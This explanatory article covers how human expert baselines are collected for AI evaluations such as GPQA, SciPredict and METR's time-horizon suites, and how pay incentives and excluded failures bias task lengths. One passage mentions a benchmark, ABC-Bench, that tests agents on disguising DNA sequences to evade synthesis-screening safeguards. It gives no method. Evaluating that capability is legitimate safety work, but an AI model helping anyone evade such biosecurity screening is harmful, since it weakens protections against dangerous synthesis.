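# Human Expert Baselines in AI Capability Evaluations

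## How expert baselines are collected

An expert baseline is the recorded performance of skilled people on the same tasks that evaluators give an AI system. Developers, research groups and government institutes test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. To interpret the scores, some evaluators also pay people, known as baseliners, to attempt the same benchmarks. Claims that a model works at expert level in biology, or can finish software jobs that take a professional several hours, usually rest on such a comparison.

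A test score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, because whoever builds a test also decides how hard it is. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outcomes of recently published experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Human specialists got about 20% right, so the models' scores of 14% to 26%, though low, were comparable to theirs.

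The choice of questions can also bias the result. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that benchmark builders often keep the questions current models get wrong, which makes the models look weaker beside people than they would on an unfiltered set. Results are also hard to compare across years. David Rein, who worked on both that paper and the science benchmark GPQA, explained why in episode 47 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk research. Models do badly on a new benchmark, improve, and finally reach the top of its range, and researchers then move on to a harder one. Anyone comparing a model from 2017 with one from 2025 has to judge by eye how much harder the later test is.

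Evaluators can compare tasks of any kind by how long they take a competent person. A task's completion time is how long a baseliner needs to finish it successfully. Evaluators can use many such times to work out an AI system's 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that the system is predicted to finish with 50% probability. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI system runs.

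Evaluators collect baselines in two main ways. In expert validation, specialists answer a benchmark's questions to check that the questions are sound and to measure how often specialists get them right. In a timed baseline, people do longer tasks, often several hours of programming, in the same computer environment as the AI system. Timed baselines aim for matched conditions, meaning that people and AI systems get the same instructions, tools and limits, so that differences in the results reflect ability.

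### Experts who answer questions

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, at roughly doctoral level. It paid specialists to write the questions. Another specialist in the same field answered each question and commented on it. The writer could then revise the question once before a third specialist answered it. Three skilled people from outside the field then tried to answer it with unrestricted access to the web. GPQA budgeted about 30 minutes for writing a question, 15 minutes for each expert check and 20 minutes for each outsider. The outsiders spent over 35 minutes on average, because they were interested and correct answers earned large bonuses. The dataset cost about $120,000, at an average of nearly $100 an hour.

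If a specialist reaches the question writer's answer without seeing the answer key, that is evidence that the question has one correct answer. The specialists agreed with the key 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions might have been faulty. But in a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist saw the key and then described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The makers treated 74% as a rough ceiling for the full set, because a model that scores higher may be getting better at guessing what mistakes question writers make.

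GPQA also tested people from outside each question's field, with access to a search engine, to show that the answers could not be found by searching. They scored 34%, according to LabIndex, an online index of AI benchmarks. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%. The questions were intended for research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Such research needs questions with a right answer that the supervisor cannot simply look up.

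The specialists' 65% accuracy on GPQA was originally largely a check on the questions, and it is a poor target for models. Developers mostly report results on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question entered Diamond if both specialists answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. The best model on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard stood at 95.45% on 1 September 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the leaderboard for new models because scores have saturated. The 95.45% and 65% figures are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of questions. According to LabIndex, the specialists' accuracy on Diamond was 81.3%. Even this figure somewhat overstates their performance, because questions were selected for Diamond based on whether these same specialists had answered them correctly.

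For SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues recruited one group of experts to build the 405 tasks and a separate group, the baseliners, to attempt them. Among the baseliners, 74.4% held doctorates, compared with 54.5% of the builders. The questions come from published experiments, and the correct answers are the results the original researchers measured, so a baseliner's wrong answer doesn't cast doubt on the question. Each baseliner answered the questions, explained their reasoning and rated their confidence, then went through the questions again with background knowledge that the builders had selected from earlier literature. The models went through the same two rounds.

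Deciding who should answer which questions was harder, because the tasks cover 33 subfields and a doctorate in one may be of little use in another. The team matched baseliners to tasks by area of expertise and published the resulting mapping. Many of the matches are sensible. For example, people in condensed matter physics, optics and engineering physics answered questions on condensed matter. Other matches are odd, such as zoology being listed among the specialisms of those who answered questions on optics, particle physics and quantum physics, and digital technologies for education being listed under catalysis.

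The size of the group may explain why some experts were only loosely matched to their tasks. The percentages that Sehwag and colleagues give for degrees, fields and countries all fit a group of 39 people. If so, about seven physicists had to cover nine physics subfields, too few to match every task closely. It is unclear whether the loose matches lowered the scores. The baseliners scored highest in physics, at 26%, and lowest in chemistry, at under 9%. The models also scored lowest in chemistry on average, which suggests that the difficulty of the tasks mattered more than who attempted them. Still, the "experts" were often scientists from neighbouring specialisms.

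### A timed session at METR

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) studies whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, and it has collected timed baselines for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most of its longer tasks come from the HCAST collection. In one mid-length HCAST task, the baseliner gets some data files and a few examples of the same data in another format, and has to work out the conversion rules and write a script that applies them. People take about 56 minutes to do this.

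Software engineers can apply to provide baselines through notices such as METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, which offers remote work at $100 an hour, at times the contractor chooses. Applicants do not strictly need a degree or a known employer. METR judges their skill by a paid sample task, which it expects to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. The sample task also lets newcomers fix technical problems before their times count. In 19 attempts at one such task that METR examined, setup took nine minutes on average, out of a total of about 1.2 hours.

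Other recruiters rely more on credentials. Mercor's undated notice for similar work, *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks*, requires three years of machine learning experience and a background at either a top-100 university or a large technology company. The next step is a work trial.

METR then matches people to tasks by broad field. In the AXRP interview, Rein argues that timing a random person off the street would reveal little, since such people do not do this work in real life. METR instead wants people who would naturally be expected to do it. The match is approximate, and Kwa and colleagues attribute some of the failed attempts to baseliners who lacked the expertise for their task.

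The engineer then connects to a server that holds the instructions and files. For the baselines in the 2025 paper, the server ran on Vivaria, METR's own platform, which also ran the AI agents (models that can use tools to act over many steps). The engineer may use a favourite code editor and search the web, but may not use chatbots or AI coding assistants. The clock runs except during breaks. METR records the screen and audio throughout the session. At the end, a program scores the work, and the attempt counts as a success if it reaches the task's target score.

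METR later reviews the recordings for cheating. It excluded failed attempts and sessions with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools, which left 286 of roughly 460 HCAST and RE-Bench attempts. Kwa and colleagues do not break the discarded attempts down by cause. The task's official length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If two baseliners take one hour and four hours, the length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because occasionally one person takes far longer than everyone else, and that time would dominate an ordinary average.

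METR's baseliners were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. The software engineers had more experience than the machine learning and cybersecurity specialists. METR may not insist on credentials, but most of the baseliners had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

These baseliners lacked context, the knowledge of a particular project or codebase that even a skilled outsider does not have. METR designs its tasks to require little context. On the page where it posts its current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

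METR collected baselines differently for two other sets of tasks. For RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, it drew on the same pool of people but gave them a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, with AI tools allowed. The other set has 66 tasks that take under a minute, such as picking out the file most likely to hold a password. METR had its own staff do these in a purpose-built web application, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every timing, which is too much error for a two-second task.

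METR had no successful baseline for 21 of the HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper, so it estimated their length from similar tasks or from test runs under looser conditions. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one such estimate. The contributor had to find and manage a playtester, whose reported hours became METR's main evidence for the length of the task, and both of them earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor vouches for the playtester's honesty but dislikes the arrangement. The contributor also reran METR's analysis without the estimated tasks and found that the overall trend hardly changed.

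Human baselines are sparsest for long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January 2026, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but measured human times for only five of them. Cost is one reason. One of the 2025 paper's authors, replying to the contributor, said baselining cost over $150,000. The January update also moved the AI agents from Vivaria to Inspect, a platform from the UK AI Security Institute, so older human times and newer AI results come from different software. METR ran several models on both platforms and found fairly small differences.

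### What the pay rewards

*ABC-Bench* tests AI agents on three laboratory-related tasks: designing DNA fragments, disguising DNA sequences to evade DNA synthesis companies' safety screening, and programming a liquid-handling robot. For the human baseline, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience. They also asked for at least a year of molecular biology or cloning experience and two years of Python programming, and they checked résumés. Baseliners had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished.

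Liu and colleagues checked for AI use less strictly than METR did. They told the baseliners not to use AI, looked at screenshots taken through the freelance marketplace Upwork, and compared the submissions by hand with AI-generated answers. A screenshot shows a chatbot only if it is on the screen at that moment, whereas METR's continuous recording shows how the baseliner developed the whole solution. Comparing submissions with AI answers can reveal some of the AI use that screenshots miss, but it would probably not detect someone who took an idea from a model and wrote the code alone.

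Unlike per-task pay, an hourly rate on its own does not penalize baseliners for persisting with a hard problem, because they earn as much for the fourth hour as for the first. It also pays slow workers more than fast ones, which is a particular problem for METR because it is trying to measure how long tasks take. METR counters this with bonuses for success and speed, but these discourage persistence again. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the overall scheme encouraged baseliners to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

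ABC-Bench paid biologists a flat $200 for finishing a task, with a limit of five hours. A biologist who finished in two hours earned $100 an hour, METR's basic rate, while one who used all five hours earned $40 an hour. Because a careful answer earned no more than a hurried one, biologists had a reason to rush, which could lower their scores. Working slowly is not a problem, since ABC-Bench reports scores and not times.

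Liu and colleagues report 175 hours of work and 34 scored submissions, plus two excluded as incomplete. That comes to nearly five hours per submission, so the pay was about $41 an hour. Most of the biologists must have worked close to the time limit, so the limit may have held their scores down more than the fee did.

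## The case for measuring AI against timed experts

METR's case for timed baselines starts from the observation that most people have some idea of what a competent colleague can finish in ten minutes, an afternoon or a week. When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025, models were clearly improving fast in some sense but could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance. The researchers wanted a measure more clearly connected to real work.

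METR's researchers also expected task length to matter because AI agents seemed to have most of the skills and knowledge needed for single steps but struggled to string many steps together. METR therefore counts only coherent pieces of work as long tasks. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

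Human time also puts very easy and very hard tasks on one scale. The 170 tasks in the 2025 suite take people between one second and about 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics processors so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster. This range let Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2 (2019) on the same chart as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). GPT-2 could not take in enough text to attempt the longer tasks, so the researchers gave it zeros on them. They thought this reasonable because GPT-3, a far more capable model, scored zero on the same tasks.

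The Epoch Capabilities Index is another way to compare models across benchmarks. It merges results from many benchmarks into a single number. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index can use more data than the time horizon, but is harder to interpret because its points do not correspond to anything outside the index.

A familiar unit also makes forecasts easier to check. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best model would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative.

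### Fixing the time or fixing the target

RE-Bench gives experts and AI agents a fixed amount of time and compares their scores, while HCAST sets a target and compares how long each takes to reach it. A fixed time suits RE-Bench's seven research problems because a solution can usually be improved further, so there is no obvious point at which to stop, but which side scores higher can depend on the time allowed. The 2024 RE-Bench paper reports that the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

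To use RE-Bench in the time-horizon calculation, Kwa and colleagues converted its scores into passes and failures. The pass mark for each problem was the average score of the experts who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. In early 2025 the leading models scored below that level, so their partial progress usually counted as failure. A year later, Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, according to Cotra. A model with that horizon should reach the average expert's score on a typical eight-hour problem more often than not.

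The 2025 paper used 97 HCAST tasks. Their designers aimed for realistic tasks that someone with a few years of professional experience could do, rather than tasks that were as hard as possible for people or AI systems. An agent can solve every one by editing text through a command line.

A task with a fixed target has a completion time only if someone reaches the target, so METR had to estimate some of the HCAST times. RE-Bench avoids this problem by scoring everyone who works for eight hours, but its designers chose that limit, so it doesn't measure how long the work takes. "Eight hours" therefore means something slightly different in HCAST, where it is a typical time among people who succeeded, than in RE-Bench, where it is the time after which the average expert had reached a certain score, though some experts scored lower.

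### From completion times to a time horizon

METR begins with the length of each task, *t*, which is the geometric mean of the successful baseliners' times. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times (about eight in the 2025 paper) and records each run as a success or a failure. The last step is to fit a curve that gives the agent's probability of success, *p*, on a task of length *t*:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

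Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR finds the values of *h* and β that best fit each model's results. When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

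Some tasks are near-copies of each other, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 one. Kwa and colleagues divide each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that a large family of similar tasks doesn't dominate the fit.

The formula is easier to use by hand when it is written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^β

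Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so (59/15)^β must equal 4, and β is ln 4 / ln(59/15), or about 1.01. Because β is so close to 1, the model's odds of success are roughly its 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. On a four-hour task the odds are 59/240, or about 1 to 4, which is a probability of about 20%. The probability is about 11% on an eight-hour task and about 92% on a five-minute task.

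A model with a 20% success rate on four-hour tasks typically succeeds every time on some of them, fails every time on others, and has mixed results on the rest, rather than having a one-in-five chance on each. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the others. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across many models. When an AI system attempted the same task repeatedly, the results were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent. A horizon therefore reflects how many tasks of a given length a model can do at least as much as how reliably it does any one of them.

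METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates. In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this growth rate more than the horizon of any particular model. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if METR had chosen unusually hard ones, every horizon would be too short, but the growth rate would hardly change.

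### How well human time predicts AI success

This calculation is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task and compared the averages with the logarithm of human time. Human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks (R² ≈ 0.83). The correlation had a magnitude of 0.91, compared with a typical correlation of 0.73 between the results of two models.

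Both figures somewhat overstate how well human time predicts AI performance. An average over many models contains less noise than one model's results, so it is easier to predict. The longest tasks also take people about 100,000 times as long as the shortest. AI systems can be expected to succeed more often at picking out a file name than at a day's programming, and a strong overall correlation can hide a weak one among tasks of more similar length.

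A task's difficulty also depends on more than its length. After accounting for length, Kwa and colleagues found that models still tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.40. Part of the explanation is what they call messiness, which they measured by checking each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features common in real work, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. Each extra feature lowered the success rate on HCAST tasks by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. The average task had only about three of these features, and none had more than eight. However, success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others.

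METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. Using results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite, they estimated how hard each task was for AI systems, mainly from which systems had solved it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, barely harder for an AI system than one that takes three.

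Equal steps on METR's chart therefore do not always represent equal progress. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction matters most for models from around GPT-4's time, whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. For some of them, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a straight line did, on all 12 of their measures. Much of that improvement came from these same models. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

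Most of METR's case holds up under the reanalysis. Human time remains a strong predictor of difficulty across the whole suite, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each AI system's general ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

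These results apply to software tasks. When METR tried to repeat its analysis on video-understanding tasks, it found only a low correlation between human time and AI success. Another group found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, who describe both findings, add that the relationship could change for software tasks longer than those in METR's suite. The curve might flatten again or become steeper, and a straight-line fit would not reveal either change.

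### Longer tasks and fewer measured times

By spring 2026, METR needed longer tasks because the best models could already do most of its existing ones. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not treat the number as exact. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR released a new suite in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about twice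 as fast as the seven-month doubling in the 2025 paper, but it may not be a new acceleration, because in January METR had already estimated doubling times of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for those released since 2024.

The November suite also has tasks that depend on judgment, where a program cannot check the answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a rating of "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

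Such results are hard to place on METR's scale because "borderline above the bar" is an expert rating that does not convert into hours. This weakens the argument, for these tasks, that human time puts all tasks on one scale. There are also few judgment tasks, so it is hard to tell how fast models are improving at them. The gap may matter in practice, because much real work resembles these tasks more than it resembles HCAST. Newsroom America notes that, in the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

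Even for tasks that a program can score, METR increasingly relies on estimates of how long people would take. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite, or about 66, had estimated times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in that suite whose lengths come from human baselines. These figures imply that about 41% of the suite's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks had estimated times, up from about 20% (21 tasks) in the 2025 paper. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates.

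The change is greatest among long tasks. Six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more had human baselines in the 2025 suite, compared with five of 31 in January 2026. These may be the same six RE-Bench problems that the 2025 paper lists with baselines, all rated at eight hours. If METR counted them the same way in January, their length was the time limit, and METR had no measured completion time for any task of eight hours or more in the 2025 suite.

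Errors in the estimated human times matter more for the horizons themselves than for their growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis but treated the human times as uncertain, including those that METR had estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual baseliners typically differ from one another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

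An error that affects all tasks equally does not change the doubling time, because it shifts every model's horizon by the same factor. An error that grows with task length would change it, because newer models' horizons depend more on the long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data that would settle it.

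## The case that incentives and effort distort the baselines

METR offered bonuses for success and speed because it needed successful attempts, the only ones that give a completion time. But Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the revised version of METR's time-horizon paper, that the bonuses also gave people a reason to guess or give up. METR leaves failed attempts out when it calculates how long a task takes. Critics argue that this makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes AI systems look weaker.

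### Why a baseliner might give up

Suppose such a scheme pays baseliners $100 an hour whether or not they succeed. If they succeed, they also get $50, or $100 if they are the fastest, for every hour the task usually takes. Someone who works on one task for eight hours and fails earns $800, or $100 an hour. Someone who finishes two four-hour tasks in the same time earns $1,200, or $150 an hour, and would earn $200 an hour by being the fastest at both.

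Baseliners receive hourly pay for as long as they keep trying, so only the bonuses make quitting attractive. A baseliner who is stuck halfway through an eight-hour task might see a 20% chance of finishing in the remaining four hours. With a $400 bonus, continuing has an expected value of $80, or $20 an hour. A new two-hour task with a $100 bonus and an 80% chance of success offers $40 an hour. Someone who is nearly done has more reason to continue, since an 80% chance of finishing the eight-hour task within the next hour is worth $320. Bonuses like these push people to abandon the attempts that are going badly, which are also the ones that would have produced the longest times.

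Guessing can pay as well as careful work. On a four-hour task, a careful baseliner who is certain to succeed earns a $200 bonus, or $50 an hour. One who submits a guess after an hour, with a one-in-four chance of being right, has the same expected bonus per hour. If the guess is right, that one hour is averaged with the times from other successful attempts.

### A human horizon of 90 minutes

People often failed the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successful attempts, out of 558 in the main text but 454 in an appendix, so the success rate was either 51% or 63%. The lower total may come from an earlier stage of the work, since the same passage of the appendix has 149 tasks and the main text has 169. Or the higher total may include sessions that METR threw out for other reasons, such as forbidden AI use.

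Most failures were on long tasks. METR's own staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks of under a minute, partly because METR had dropped any task that more than one person failed. On the longer tasks, the success rate was often below 50%.

METR also fitted the curve it uses for models to its human baseliners' results. Because it paid them for up to eight hours per task, it expected their 50% horizon to be around eight hours, but it was about 90 minutes. Taken at face value, this would mean that AI had overtaken the baseliners by spring 2025, when OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

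Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low. They believe a substantial fraction of the failures had causes that do not apply to models: the pay scheme, a lack of the right expertise, or perhaps an interruption or boredom. This is plausible but unmeasured, and they describe some of the reasons for giving up as unclear. A direct test would be to pay some baseliners differently and see whether more of them finish.

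METR does not make the same allowance for models. It examined 32 failed attempts by OpenAI's o1 and attributed 16 to the model abandoning the task too early, for example by submitting an answer without checking it. Those attempts lower o1's horizon, while an engineer who stops early has no effect on the task's official length. The difference has a rationale, since METR uses human attempts to measure the task and AI attempts to measure the model. But as a result, METR compares all of a model's attempts with only the successful human ones.

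### What the missing failures do to task lengths

Suppose five people attempt a task. Three finish, after one, two and four hours, and two quit, after three and eight hours. METR's method uses only the three successes, whose geometric mean is two hours. Treating the quitters as if they had finished when they stopped raises the figure to about 2.9 hours.

Even 2.9 hours is too low, because both people who quit would have needed longer than they spent. Statisticians handle such cases with survival analysis, which treats an attempt abandoned at three hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than three hours. If completion times follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), survival analysis gives a typical time of about 3.9 hours here, nearly twice the official figure. In a January note on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) agreed that survival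 analysis would raise its estimates of task length.

The size of the correction depends on how often people take extremely long. Korenblit, a data science student who refitted METR's published data on individual attempts, found that very long times are more common than a log-normal distribution predicts. A heavier-tailed distribution predicted the times better, and the Weibull, a common choice in survival analysis, did worst. Any estimate of how long the people who quit would have needed is therefore rather uncertain.

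*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* argues that METR's baselines tend to underestimate how long tasks take, especially hard ones, because METR averaged only the successful attempts, let people drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and mostly cut them off at eight hours. It compares two imaginary tasks, one that takes people between one and ten hours and another that takes between one and 100, with every time in each range equally likely. With an eight-hour cut-off, the successful times on both tasks are spread evenly between one and eight hours, so METR's method would rate both at about four hours, even though about 78% of people would finish the first task and 7% the second.

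METR gives two reasons for using successes only. First, finding out how the chance of success rises with time on each task would take many more baselines than it could collect. Second, METR considers many failures irrelevant. This second argument is strong when a baseliner lacked the expertise for a task, because METR is trying to time people who have that expertise. It is weak when a competent engineer got bored and quit after three hours, because that failure shows the task would have taken the engineer longer than three hours. A wrong guess after ten minutes shows almost nothing about the length of the task. Without a count of each kind of failure, it is impossible to say how much of the bias the argument justifies.

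Kwa and colleagues accept that there is a bias, and expect that their ratings for long tasks may be too low, which may lead them to underestimate the pace of AI progress. The contributor suspects the opposite error in tasks that nobody finished, whose lengths METR had to estimate. METR rated the easy version of the contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. If measured lengths are too short and estimated lengths too long, and the estimated tasks are mostly the hard ones, METR's scale exaggerates how much longer the hard tasks are, and progress looks faster than it is.

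### Comparing models with people who also fail

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes including the human failures in the comparison with models rather than explaining them away. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, but METR's own baseliners succeeded less than half the time on long tasks. Extending the curve fitted to their results implies that people would complete about 22% of 16-hour tasks and about 3% of month-long ones. The post therefore measures the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the baseliners.

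That length is the point where the two fitted curves cross. If the model has a 50% horizon *h*ₘ and a steepness βₘ, and the people have *h*ₚ and βₚ, the curves cross at a length *t* given by

log *t* = (βₘ log *h*ₘ − βₚ log *h*ₚ)/(βₘ − βₚ)

For the people, a horizon of 1.5 hours and a 22% success rate at 16 hours imply a βₚ of about 0.53. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of about 1.01, so its success rate fell roughly twice as steeply with task length. The model would succeed about 92% of the time on a five-minute task and the people about 82%, but on an eight-hour task the model's rate would be 11% and the people's 29%. The curves cross at a little over half an hour. For GPT-5, the post gives a crossing point of 4.5 hours, about twice the model's 50% horizon.

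Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. By simple extrapolation, the faster trend reaches one-month tasks in December 2026 and the slower one reaches them in November 2030.

Part of this speed comes from the formula. As a model's curve becomes as flat as the human one, βₘ − βₚ approaches zero and the crossing point goes to infinity, even if the model is improving steadily. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports this result for Claude Opus 4.5. That horizon is over 800,000 years, though the suite's longest tasks take people about a day or two of continuous work. In the discussion there, the proposal's author concedes that such horizons are very sensitive to the human baselines. The estimated date at which models match people at every task length is less sensitive, and a stronger baseline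 moves it from early to late 2026.

The proposal is right that 50% is an arbitrary bar. Someone choosing between a model and a freelancer for a job should consider that freelancers also fail, get bored and leave for better-paid work. But METR's human failure rates came from one payment scheme, which rewarded people for dropping tasks that were going badly. A model could pass the proposed test by persisting where the baseliners had a financial reason to stop, so the test is a poor measure of what skilled people can do when they have good reason to finish. The extrapolation to one month is weaker still, because it extends the human curve far beyond any task that METR timed.

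### How much the failures change the results

ErnestScribbler quantified much of this in November 2026. Counting failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, and allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The critics are therefore right about the direction of the bias, and its size is not trivial.

The correction is smaller than other uncertainties, however. METR estimated a time horizon of four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Raising the estimate by 28% to 47% gives roughly six to seven hours, well inside that interval. With horizons doubling every seven months, the correction equals two and a half to four months of progress.

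The correction changed doubling times by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, so it hardly affects the growth rate. This fits what one of the paper's authors said in reply to the HCAST contributor, that METR is most sure that growth is exponential, less sure of the doubling time, and least sure of any exact horizon. The small change also suggests that METR's worry about underestimating the pace of progress was mostly unfounded, at least for the failed attempts.

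No one has tested whether stronger baseliners took the harder tasks. METR argues that even errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much, because its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. A rough calculation supports this for the long-run trend. If baseliners on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those on the shortest, and the difference built up evenly in between, the true range of task lengths would be 20,000-fold. That range is only 7.5% wider on a logarithmic scale, which would shorten a doubling time of 212 days to about 197.

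The argument is weaker for recent models, whose horizons depend on a much narrower range of tasks. If the same twofold error builds up between one hour and 16 hours, a model series that seems to have doubled its horizon four times has really doubled it five times, and the measured doubling time is 25% too long. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has raised the related concern that, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines, a consistent error in their estimated lengths could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. METR accepts this concern.

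### What evaluators would need to publish

Outsiders could do these reanalyses only because METR publishes data on individual attempts, not just a single length for each task. At a minimum, evaluators would need to report how many people tried each task, how many succeeded, and how long the others worked before they stopped. Those figures would distinguish the contributor's two hypothetical tasks. A count of excluded sessions by cause would also settle whether METR's baseliners succeeded 51% or 63% of the time.

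The reasons for failure are harder to report, but METR could look for them in its recordings of baseliners' screens. Its researchers have already watched 50 recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Across the sample, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to forward a network port. The official lengths of short tasks may therefore depend heavily on how long the instructions are. This could partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems. A similar review of the failed attempts could show how many people lacked the expertise, how many guessed and how many stopped.

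Outsiders would need to know which attempts came from the same person to find out whether stronger baseliners took the harder tasks. If each baseliner had an anonymous code, outsiders could compare people who had attempted the same tasks and see which tasks the fastest of them attempted next.

If evaluators published the pay scheme, readers could work out when quitting made financial sense, but not how many people quit for that reason. Evaluators can see from the records that someone stopped after three hours, but they would have to vary the pay to learn whether the same person would have finished in five for a larger bonus or a flat fee.

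## Which people, tools and budgets make a comparison fair

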